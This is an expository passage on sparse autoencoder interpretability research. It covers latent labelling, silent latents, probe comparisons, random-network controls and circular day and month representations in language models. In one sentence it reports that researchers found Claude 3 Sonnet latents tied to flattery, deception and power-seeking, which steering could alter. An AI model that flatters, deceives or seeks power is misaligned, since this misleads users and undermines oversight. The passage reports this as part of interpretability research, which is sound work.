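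### Looking for an equivalent neuron

If a single neuron already responded to Arabic script as the latent does, the dictionary would have added nothing. Bricken and colleagues looked through the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron and found Arabic script in just one example, for one neuron. The latent's direction has coefficients with an absolute value of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest by absolute value are negative.

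A direction spread over many neurons could still behave much like one neuron, because the neurons' contributions can cancel. The group therefore compared the activity of latent 3450 with that of individual neurons over the same 40 million or so tokens. The neuron that tracked the latent best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic script is only a small part of that mixture. This neuron is also the closest to the Hebrew latent, with a correlation of 0.1. The superposition hypothesis predicts this kind of sharing, because Hebrew and Arabic rarely appear together. In a second model, trained from a different random start, the nearest latent had a correlation of 0.91 with latent 3450.

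### Labels written by a language model

These checks required a formula and a good deal of attention for each latent. To judge ordinary latents, one member of the group scored 412 ranges of activity from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The score reflected how specific the activity was and how well both the activity and the effect on the output fitted an explanation. The group considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the scorer couldn't form a hypothesis.

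To label larger numbers of latents, the group used Claude, following the method that others had used for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. Claude reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a short label. It then gets the label and new passages, without the latent's values, and predicts how active the latent will be on each token. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual values over 60 passages of nine tokens each, or 540 predictions per latent. It is 1 if the predictions put the tokens in the right order and about 0 if the predicted order is unrelated to the actual one. Even a sensible label can lose points, as "Arabic script" would for latent 3450, because it would lead Claude to predict activity on "al-", where the latent is off.

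Half of the passages come from across the latent's range of activity, since a rare latent would almost never be active in random text. In a separate test, Claude had to use the explanation to pick out the tokens that a latent makes more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Latents scored higher than neurons on both tests, as they did when humans scored them.

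Automated labelling saves human effort but takes a lot of computation. Bricken and colleagues estimated that predicting the values of 100,000 latents on a single text of 4,096 tokens by the simplest method would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices. The scores are also noisy. Shi and colleagues report that in the audit of SAEBench, differences between dictionaries were only 1.8 times as large as the noise. They also report a comparison from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), in which dictionaries with partly random, untrained parameters scored 0.87 and trained ones scored 0.90.

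### Why top examples mislead

The quickest way to label a unit is to read the texts that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this method in 2021 on BERT, an older language model from Google, and Shi and colleagues summarise the results. Annotators read sets of sentences and noted any pattern they found. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest values on a single coordinate of the model's final layer, others contained those with the highest values along a random direction, and others contained random sentences.

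| Source of the sentences | Sets in which annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| 25 single coordinates | 80% |
| 33 random directions | 82% |
| 29 random sets of sentences | 14% |

The results had no confidence intervals, but the gap between random directions and random sentences is too large to be explained by annotators seeing patterns everywhere. The gap probably exists because similar sentences have similar activation vectors. The sentences farthest along any direction tend to come from the same region of the space, so they resemble one another whether or not the model uses that direction.

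The pattern annotators found also depended on the collection of texts. For one coordinate, they confidently described a pattern in each of three collections, but no two descriptions were compatible. Across four collections, they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per coordinate. A description that fits only one collection may reflect the texts in it rather than what the coordinate represents.

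Bricken and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by dividing the range between zero and the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampling from each. They note that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning to someone who reads only their top examples. Sampling the whole range can expose such neurons, but only an intervention can show that the model uses the direction.

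### A well-aligned latent that stays silent

Comparing directions may not be enough, even when the true features are known, as in a toy model. A common rule counts a feature as recovered if some latent's direction has a dot product of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction, ignoring the sign. Bal applied this rule to the toy model that represented 22 of 32 features well in 8 dimensions, using a TopK dictionary with 128 latents and k = 4. All 22 of those features counted as recovered.

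Bal then presented each feature on its own 500 times. For two of the 22, the matching latent was never active, although the dot products were 0.9997 and 0.9998. This happened because features in toy models tend to form opposed pairs. Features 1 and 8 pointed in opposite directions, and latent 78 pointed along feature 1. When feature 8 was present, the latent's sum was negative, so the ReLU set it to zero. The latent could not detect feature 8, but it could still be used to change it. Pushing the activation vector against the latent's direction raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average.

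The result depends as much on the matching rule as on the dictionary. If the rule had kept the sign, latent 78 would have scored −0.9997 for feature 8 and would not have counted as a match. The rule also keeps only the closest latent, so it would overlook another that pointed in the right direction but was slightly less aligned. Bal also reports that in one run with a poorly tuned dictionary (k = 13), a latent with a dot product of 0.92 never activated because other latents always had larger sums.

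According to the paper's abstract, up to 77 percent of the matches in the poorly tuned dictionary were silent. That figure includes the nearest latent for each of the 22 features, though most of those features had not reached the 0.90 threshold. In a later run, 18 features reached the threshold, and three of their latents were silent.

Bal also tried the test on a published dictionary for GPT-2 small, with 83 hand-written concepts and a threshold of only 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and the latent for one of them was silent, but seven cases are too few to estimate a rate. A single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which is more worrying. Latents in language models can also fail to activate on some cases of their feature because more specific latents activate instead.

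### When a labelled probe is less work

A researcher can also start with a property and fit a probe to find its direction, rather than start with a latent and look for its property, as in the checks so far. For Arabic script, a formula already labels the tokens, so a researcher could fit a probe in one short training run without any dictionary. An even simpler method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation vector for inputs without the property from the average for inputs with it. If French texts average (2.1, 0.9) and other texts average (0.1, 0.9), the difference is (2, 0), which points along the French direction, (1, 0).

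Researchers would still have to do the interventions, but with a probe they don't have to train a dictionary, search it or label what they find. Experiments have to settle whether a probe also detects the property better, and board games offer an unusually clean test because the labels follow from the rules.

Karvonen and colleagues (2024), whose results Shi and colleagues report, used a model trained on transcripts of chess moves. Such a model can track the board to predict legal moves. Their coverage score measures how well single latents detect properties of the board, while their board reconstruction score combines latents. For each property, they take every latent that was right at least 95 percent of the time on training games, and predict the property whenever any of these latents is active.

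| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best dictionaries | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Dictionaries for an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The dictionaries clearly captured information about the board, since dictionaries for an untrained model did far worse. But much of that information seems to be spread over several latents that are each reliable but incomplete, like the latents for Arabic script. Part of the gap between the probes and the dictionaries exists because only the probes were trained with labels.

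High probe scores need checking too. On an untrained model, probes reached 0.89 for castling rights, because these can be guessed from the move number and the form of the transcript. A dictionary may also fail to find a property because the model doesn't represent it well. Probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of 15 strategic concepts, and dictionaries did worst on the same ones.

Labels can also provide a reference for judging latents. Shi and colleagues describe work by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". One can use labelled prompts to compute a supervised dictionary with directions for named attributes, such as which of the two names comes first. A supervised dictionary can represent this two-valued attribute with one direction, but a sparse autoencoder spread it over at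 least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no clear shared meaning.

The same group also tested control by checking whether editing a few latents could have the same effect as swapping in the activation vector from a different prompt. Trained dictionaries did much better at this than one whose directions had stayed random. A dictionary can therefore capture something useful about a task even if its individual latents are hard to interpret.

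### Probes under difficult conditions

Chess offers plenty of correct labels. A dictionary might have an advantage when labels are few or unreliable, because its latents could already represent features that a probe would otherwise have to learn. Kantamneni, Engels and Rajamanoharan (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. According to Shi and colleagues, they tried four conditions: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Probes that used latents did better than ordinary logistic regression on some datasets, but worse on average in every condition.

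The group also combined both kinds of probe, but found no combination that consistently beat a combination of ordinary methods alone. Latents had seemed promising for detecting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the group calls its findings "substantially more negative" than those it had published a few months earlier.

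A reader objected that *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* compared methods at only one fixed layer. If the model represents a property with a few directions at another layer, a probe can still recover it by combining many weak signals at the chosen layer, while a handful of latents can't. The reply was that this does favour probes somewhat but probably makes little difference. Testing every method at several layers would settle the question.

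AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests methods for detecting concepts and for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations. It uses 500 concepts and two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. Shi and colleagues report that difference in means, linear probes and a light form of fine-tuning were the best detectors, and that latents did worse than five supervised methods.

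For steering, a language model graded each text from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and containing the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is close to zero if any grade is, so a text that repeats the concept but makes no sense scores badly.

| Steering method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Light fine-tuning | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
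| Latents | 0.165 |

Asking the model to include the concept in its text worked best. The comparison was slightly unfair to latents on the smaller Gemma model, because the only available dictionary came from the version without chat training.

Google DeepMind gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025. A team with limited resources could reasonably make that choice without believing that latents fail to match features, if other methods take less work and do better on named concepts.

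### Better labels and better encoders

Latents scored low on steering in AxBench partly because the benchmark used automatically written labels to choose a latent for each concept. Shi and colleagues report that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervised data to label and choose latents instead. Steering with latents then came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, although prompting remained better. This probably puts latents well ahead of difference in means. It also shows that a dictionary can contain a good direction and still score badly because someone picked the wrong latent. But the improvement came from labelled examples, so the dictionary no longer saves researchers the work of labelling.

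Errors can also come from the encoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines data that combine familiar features in new ways, on which both linear probes and sparse autoencoders fail. The group replaced the encoder's single step with a separate search for the best latent values for each activation vector. Results on such data improved substantially, even when the search used directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned, so those directions were better than the encoder's readings suggested. The search adds computation each time someone uses the dictionary.

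Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, report that latents allow more precise control over a concept than the model's own activations do, provided one weakens the relevant activity instead of removing it completely. This comparison doesn't include probes, so it doesn't conflict with the AxBench results.

### Properties that nobody had named

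A probe can only detect a property that someone has already thought of. Defenders of sparse autoencoders argue that the method is mainly useful for finding the properties no one has thought of, and that tests with a fixed list of concepts can't measure this. For example, besides the main latent for base64, Bricken and colleagues found one that few people would have thought to collect labelled examples for. It responds only to single digits within base64 text. It picks up a quirk in how the model splits text into tokens, and this helps the model predict what comes next.

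Researchers studying Claude 3 Sonnet found latents that seemed to respond to flattery, deception, power-seeking and vulnerabilities in code. Changing some of these latents altered the model's output accordingly. These examples were selected successes, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody measured how well the latents would work as detectors.

Marks and colleagues (2025), as described by Shi and colleagues, ran a better test. They trained a classifier to recognise professions from a small model's activations, using data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. They then computed which latents influenced the classifier and found 67. A person read through these and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group the classifier did worst on rose from 24.4 to 76.0 percent. Removing 55 random latents left it at 24.4. In the larger Gemma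 2 2B, the same procedure raised accuracy from 18.2 to 50.0 percent. After they retrained the classifiers on the edited activations, accuracy reached 89.0 percent for the small model and 92.9 percent for Gemma, close to that of classifiers trained on balanced data.

The person needed no examples labelled by gender and could have removed a cue that nobody had suspected. The work was manageable because the causal analysis had narrowed the dictionary to 67 latents. However, the group had planted the cue and knew what it was. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simple methods could identify spurious correlations about as well as latents could. None of these comparisons measures how often a dictionary reveals a useful property that simpler methods would have missed.

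## The argument that large feature counts come from the method

The designer chooses the size of a dictionary, so a sceptic can argue that the roughly 12 million live latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet don't show that the model has millions of features. Mixed neurons and long lists of readable latents make superposition look plausible, but on the sceptic's view both would appear even if a layer had no more features than dimensions.

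### Mixed neurons without a shortage

Rotating the feature directions away from the neuron axes is enough to make neurons respond to several features, even when no directions overlap. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) describe another cause, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Random starting weights happen to favour the same neuron for two features, and training then makes this permanent.

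Their network resembles the toy model of Elhage's group without the bias, but it has at least as many neurons as features. Each input contains exactly one feature, and the loss charges for activity in the middle layer. Feature i contributes

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ Σ |Wᵢₖ|

where j runs over the other features and k over the neurons. The first term pushes Wᵢ towards length one, the second penalises positive overlaps and the third is the charge for activity.

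If we ignore overlaps, the first term makes each weight w grow in magnitude at a rate of 4(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|w|, while the penalty shrinks it at the constant rate λ. Weights with magnitude above λ/(4(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. With λ = 0.04, this threshold is 0.1 when the squared length of Wᵢ is 0.9, and 0.5 when it is 0.98. Neurons drop out one by one until the feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one that started with the largest weight.

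In a layer of m neurons, two features favour the same neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, they interfere, and only the stronger feature stays on the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the ReLU hides the overlap and both features stay, with weights 1 and −1. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so we should expect about n²/(4m) shared neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the formula fairly well, and a few neurons were polysemantic even with sixteen neurons per feature. Since the two features on a shared neuron have opposite directions, overlapping directions don't prove a shortage either.

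The group found that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. But this may not explain much of the mixing in language models. In this network a neuron can serve at most two features, because a third would have the same sign as one of them. The neuron that Bricken's group described responds to four unrelated things. The network's features also never occur together, so two features on one neuron never cancel out. If they sometimes occurred together, the resulting errors would push training to separate them. In Bal's control run, which also had no shortage of dimensions, features occurred independently and activity was not penalized, and no sharing remained after enough training. Most unrelated properties rarely occur together in real text, so the assumption that features never do has some basis. The possibility of incidental mixing is a good reason not to infer a shortage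 of dimensions from mixed neurons, but it doesn't explain neurons with many meanings well.

### Why extra latents lower the loss

Estimates of how many features a layer has come from dictionaries rather than neurons, and the training objective can favour extra latents even when there is nothing for them to represent. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) showed this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, using constructed data with exactly two true features. Each 100-dimensional activation vector comes from one of two Gaussian clouds, so the ideal dictionary has two latents, one per cloud. A dictionary of 1,000 random directions nevertheless had a lower training loss than this ideal dictionary.

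A simpler calculation shows how this can happen. The ideal dictionary rebuilds only the centre of each cloud. If the points scatter around the centre with a variance of 1 in each of the 100 dimensions, this adds 100 to the average squared error. We can then add two latents for each of the 98 directions at right angles to both centres, one pointing each way, with an encoder bias of −λ/2. When a point lies a distance r > λ/2 from the centre along one of these directions, the matching latent takes the value r − λ/2, which lowers the loss for that point by (r − λ/2)². On other points the latent is off and does not change the loss.

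With λ = 1, these 196 latents lower the average loss by about 41. With λ = 4, they lower it by only about 1.1, and four or five of them are active on a typical point. However high the penalty, some points lie far enough out for the extra latents to lower the loss. A TopK dictionary has no penalty, but training one also favors extra latents, because pointing different latents at different parts of one cloud can reduce the error.

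The extra latents in this example represent noise, so nobody could label them sensibly. In a language model, the scatter around a feature is probably not pure noise, since similar texts tend to have similar activation vectors. Latents that divide up the scatter could then each respond to recognisably similar passages, and people could label them convincingly.

Extra latents can also lower the loss without any noise. In the earlier worked example with two neurons, the third latent did so even though the other two could already rebuild the vector exactly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves more generally that, under an L1 penalty, a new direction can lower the loss even when the existing directions already span the space that the inputs occupy. Training can also move spare latents away from the ones they duplicate, because a dictionary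 padded with copies is not at a local minimum of the loss.

The objective can also produce too few latents. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) analyses splitting, in which one feature becomes several latents, and hedging, in which one latent mixes several features. Earlier work had associated splitting with wide dictionaries. The paper argues that both splitting and hedging can occur in narrow dictionaries, and that both result from having to reconstruct the activations accurately with few active latents. Both depend on how often features occur together, even if the features are uncorrelated. For example, two independent features that are each present half the time occur together on a quarter of inputs.

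*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves that mixing features reduces the error in a small case with two features at right angles and two latents, only one of which may be active at a time. Suppose each feature has the value 1 when present, and the first latent turns by an angle θ from the first feature towards the second. On inputs with only the first feature, the squared error rises from 0 to sin²θ. On inputs with both, it falls from 1 to 1 − sin 2θ. For small angles, the rise grows with the square of θ but the fall grows in proportion to θ, so some turning lowers the overall error if the features ever occur together. If they occur together a tenth as often as the first occurs alone, the best angle is about 6 degrees. If the two cases are equally common, it is about 32 degrees.

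The number of latents is therefore a poor estimate of the number of features. But the same pressures would exist whether a layer of 100 dimensions had 50 features or 50,000, so they are no reason to think the true number is small.

### Readable latents in untrained networks

Readable latents would be better evidence of learned features if only trained networks had them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. As a control, they also used the trained models but replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token appeared.

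A language model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction error and similar measures also did not reliably distinguish trained networks from random ones.

The overlap does not occur in every model. Random versions of the smaller Pythia models scored lower than the trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model, as had Karvonen's group in the chess model. Even in the large models, the latents themselves differed when Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one's activity was spread over different tokens. Latents in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in trained networks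 responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract properties. The labelling score does not reflect this difference because "the word dog" is as easy to check as a subtle idea, and often easier.

A random network may also have readable latents because its input is already sparse. If the input to a layer is f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

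f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂) + … + fₙ(Wdₙ)

The features keep their values and only their directions change. Text contains such features from the start. Each position holds one of tens of thousands of tokens. Even if the vectors are random, each token has its own, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. The control removes this structure by no longer giving each token a fixed vector, and the control's scores fall to chance.

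A latent for the word "dog" in a random transformer may be accurate, even though it reflects the text rather than anything the transformer has learned. If token identities count as features, even a random transformer has more features than dimensions, so sceptics can't use it as an example of a dictionary that finds many features where there are few.

Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can create apparent sparsity. They gave a small random network either sparse features or dense Gaussian noise as input, and trained dictionaries on its outputs. At the same reconstruction error, the dictionaries for the sparse inputs were only slightly sparser than those for the noise. A sparse and accurate reconstruction can therefore come partly from the network's architecture. They leave open whether preserving or creating sparsity matters more in random transformers, and do not claim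 that dictionaries learn nothing more from trained transformers.

### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a trained language model but limits what training can change in the dictionary. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents and were trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder weights stayed at their random starting values, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move as long as its dot product with its starting direction stayed at least 0.8.

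This experiment produced the automated labelling scores of 0.87 and 0.90 mentioned earlier, where guessing would score 0.5. The soft-frozen version comes closest to full training, at 0.88 in the detailed results. The table gives the other scores for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160. The probes predict a concept, such as the language of a text, from the best one or five latents. The editing test changes one fact about a subject while trying to leave others unchanged, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan without changing the language Parisians speak.

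| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probe, one latent | Probe, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single restricted dictionary matches the trained one on every test. The paper's abstract compares the trained dictionary with whichever restricted one did best on each test, so the gap looks smaller than it is for any single restricted design. Across three layers in two language models, with three runs of each dictionary, fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probes and 20 of 30 on editing.

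The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. Shi and colleagues describe its directions as barely moving from their starting points, but the minimum dot product of 0.8 allows a turn of up to 37 degrees. If r is the random start and f is a feature direction at right angles to it, the decoder can move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a dot product of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.02. The group calculates that the decoder has almost no chance of reaching a given feature direction exactly, but a partial match may be enough for these tests. Still, this freedom can't fully explain the scores. Raising the minimum from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts the largest possible coefficient of f from 0.6 to 0.31, but it lowered the single-latent probe score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

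The automated labelling score depends on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and it could still learn freely when the decoder was frozen. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7. Automated labelling can therefore detect random activation patterns, but it is a poor test of the dictionary's directions.

The editing test has a different weakness. One frozen-decoder dictionary for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance, and its probes did no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained dictionary. Because a useless dictionary can score this close to a trained one, similar editing scores are weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

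The earlier editing results on the sentences about Mary and John showed that a more specific test can separate trained dictionaries from ones with frozen random decoders. But Makelov and colleagues found that trained dictionaries did better only when they were trained on such sentences. Dictionaries trained on general web text did no better than the ones with random decoders, and edits using the web-text dictionaries often had to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect. So the test shows that training can produce useful directions, but not that a general-purpose dictionary has found them.

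Tests also need a control that should get the best score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses synthetic data with 16,384 known features. It includes random and shuffled dictionaries, along with a perfect one whose 4,096 latents are built from the true directions and values. A good test should rank the perfect dictionary first and the random ones last.

### Missing features that are really there

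*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also includes a test with known features. The test used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation vector combined about 20 of them. Four kinds of autoencoder were trained with settings that matched the data, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once. Three of them, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of different sizes), explained about 67 percent of the variance. Yet BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 directions, counting any dot product above 0.8 as a match.

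Explaining 67 percent of the variance is easier than it sounds. If a vector in 100 dimensions is rescaled to length one, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a dot product of about 0.35 with it, and so accounts for about 12 percent of its squared length. If each of 20 successive choices removed 12 percent of what was left, only about 8 percent would remain. This rough estimate assumes a careful search, which an encoder doesn't perform, but it shows that a dictionary can rebuild most of a vector without containing any of the directions that produced it. The similar figure for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries is therefore weak evidence by itself that their latents match features.

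The test supports the sceptic's doubts about dictionaries, but not the conclusion that there are few features, because the data contained 32 times as many features as dimensions. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, although it differs from BatchTopK only in using the same number of active latents for every vector. The group suggests that this stricter rule leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

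TopK did worse when feature frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. In that test, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. TopK also had no clear advantage on Gemma, where its restricted versions again scored close to the fully trained one. Its success may therefore depend on unusually simple data.

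A sparse autoencoder's settings can matter as much as its design. In Bal's small network, raising k from 4 to 13 cut TopK's recovery from all of the represented features to 11 percent of them, while reducing reconstruction error by a factor of 34. Choosing between these two values of k by reconstruction error would have meant picking the worse one. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports even worse recovery. Across 200 runs with 256 known features each, the dictionaries matched 0.42 percent of the features, and no penalty the experimenters tried came close to fixing this. Doubling the number of latents from 256 to 512 helped most, raising the share of matched features from 0.1 to 3.6 percent at one setting, although splitting appeared in 5 of 20 runs. A dictionary with more latents than there are features can therefore find more real features but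 also add spurious ones.

Dictionaries can also miss features in a trained language model. In the sentences about Mary and John, one attention head in GPT-2 small (a component that moves information between positions in the text) represents both the repeated name and the name the model should answer with. Removing either affects the model's preference for the right name by a similar amount. Makelov and colleagues trained dictionaries on this head with a wide range of settings and found latents for many of the answer names but few of the repeated ones. The directions for the answer names were slightly longer, so the group suspected that they were crowding out the others. As the group subtracted more of the answer-name directions from the activations, more latents for repeated names appeared.

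## The argument that some features are not single directions

The linear representation formula gives each feature one direction and one value. If a layer instead represents a property as a position on a circle or along a curve, the number of features depends on how one divides up the shape. A dictionary can have more latents than a layer has features, but for such properties there may be no correct number of features to compare with the number of latents.

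### Seven days in two dimensions

Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), and each later day is another 51.4 degrees around the circle. The dot product is 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart.

One can treat each day as a feature, with the value 1 when the text names that day and 0 otherwise. Seven features then share two dimensions. If only one day is present at a time, a readout can recover each feature by taking the dot product with that day's direction, subtracting 0.62, applying a ReLU and rescaling the result. This gives 1 for that day and 0 for the other six. A linear readout would explain only a third of the variance in each day's value if the days are equally common. By the definitions used so far, this is superposition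 in the strong sense, but fewer features can also describe the same seven points.

| What counts as a feature | Features | Dimensions | More features than dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each day | 7 | 2 | yes |
| Each coordinate (the cosine and sine of the angle) | 2 | 2 | no |
| The position on the circle | 1 | 2 | no |

The activation vectors are the same in every row. If a layer with 1,000 dimensions held 300 such circles in separate planes, it would have 2,100 features by the first count and 300 by the last.

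Counting dimensions instead partly solves this problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) add up the dimensions that each feature's shape occupies and call it superposition when the total exceeds m. The 300 circles need 600 dimensions, so they fit in the layer without overlapping. With 600 circles the total would be 1,200, and some would have to overlap. Circles and curves can therefore be in superposition too, but the number of latents no longer shows whether they are.

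### When a plane holds one feature

Any two features can be plotted together in a plane, so a definition of a two-dimensional feature has to exclude pairs that are merely plotted together. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* calls a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a location, and dog breeds are an example of parts that never occur together. A full circle is irreducible because, however one rotates the axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

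Seven exact points on a circle, one for each day of the week, would fail this test if it were applied strictly, because a straight line passes through any two of them and those two days need only one dimension. The group expected real data to break the strict rules, so it gave clusters of points graded scores. One score measures how many points lie close to a single line, and the other measures how well one coordinate predicts the other.

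### Circles in trained models

The group found its candidates with sparse autoencoders. Four latents, one for each direction along two axes, can rebuild every point on a circle, but most points need two of them at once. The sparsity penalty favours many latents spaced around the circle, so that one latent is nearly enough for each point. Because neighbouring latents have similar directions, the group clustered latents by that similarity, rebuilt the activation vectors from one cluster at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the combined scores, and all three showed circles in calendar order. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months.

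To test whether models use the circles, the group gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly.

The group then fitted a linear map from the activation vector at the day's token to a circle. They moved the point on the circle to a different day, set everything outside the circle's plane to its average and let the model finish. In early layers of both larger models, this shifted the prediction towards the new day's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. In Mistral, the plane identified from the dictionary cluster worked nearly as well. When the group tried points at other angles and distances from the centre, Mistral's answer changed with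 the angle.

This is good evidence that the plane encodes the day of the week, but it does not show whether the plane holds one feature or seven. Moving the point from Monday to Thursday is the same change as switching off a Monday direction and switching on a Thursday one. The result also does not show that the models add days or months by rotating the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B represents months in a circle but calculates six months after August by adding 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, as decimal arithmetic requires, rather than every 12.

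### Whether anything lies between two days

If the circle represents a continuous quantity, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also have a meaning. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that adding "very early on" before a day moves its point towards the previous day, and adding "very late on" moves it towards the next. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) finds that distances along such curves match distances between the model's predictions.

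Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the space between the days directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the activation vector around the ring in equal steps at layer 2. The model's predictions hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The same steps at layer 28, close to the output, changed the predictions more smoothly, which may explain why the earlier steering results looked continuous.

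The time of day moved the point by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. In prompts that stopped just before naming an hour, pushing the point halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute. An equally large push along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday ring.

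The group also wrote prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday". The activation vector stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days and moved towards the centre, by 21 to 27 percent when the two days were equally likely. This looks more like one day stored at reduced strength than a sum of two half-strength day features, which would have fallen between the two lines.

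In natural text, the points for each day were widely scattered at first. Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days into the same passages and subtracted the shift the days shared. The points then formed seven separate clusters, with nothing systematic between them.

For weekdays, seven separate states fit the evidence better than a continuous ring. However, the layer-2 pattern partly reflects the weekday words among the model's possible outputs, and researchers do not fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others. Gaps are also less surprising with only seven days than they would be for a quantity with many values.

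### A curve for counting characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line. The model can predict where each line will break in text wrapped to a fixed width. To do this, it has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains, compare that number with the line width and check whether the next word fits.

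The group averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher relying on the probe alone might have concluded that the model stores the count along a single direction.

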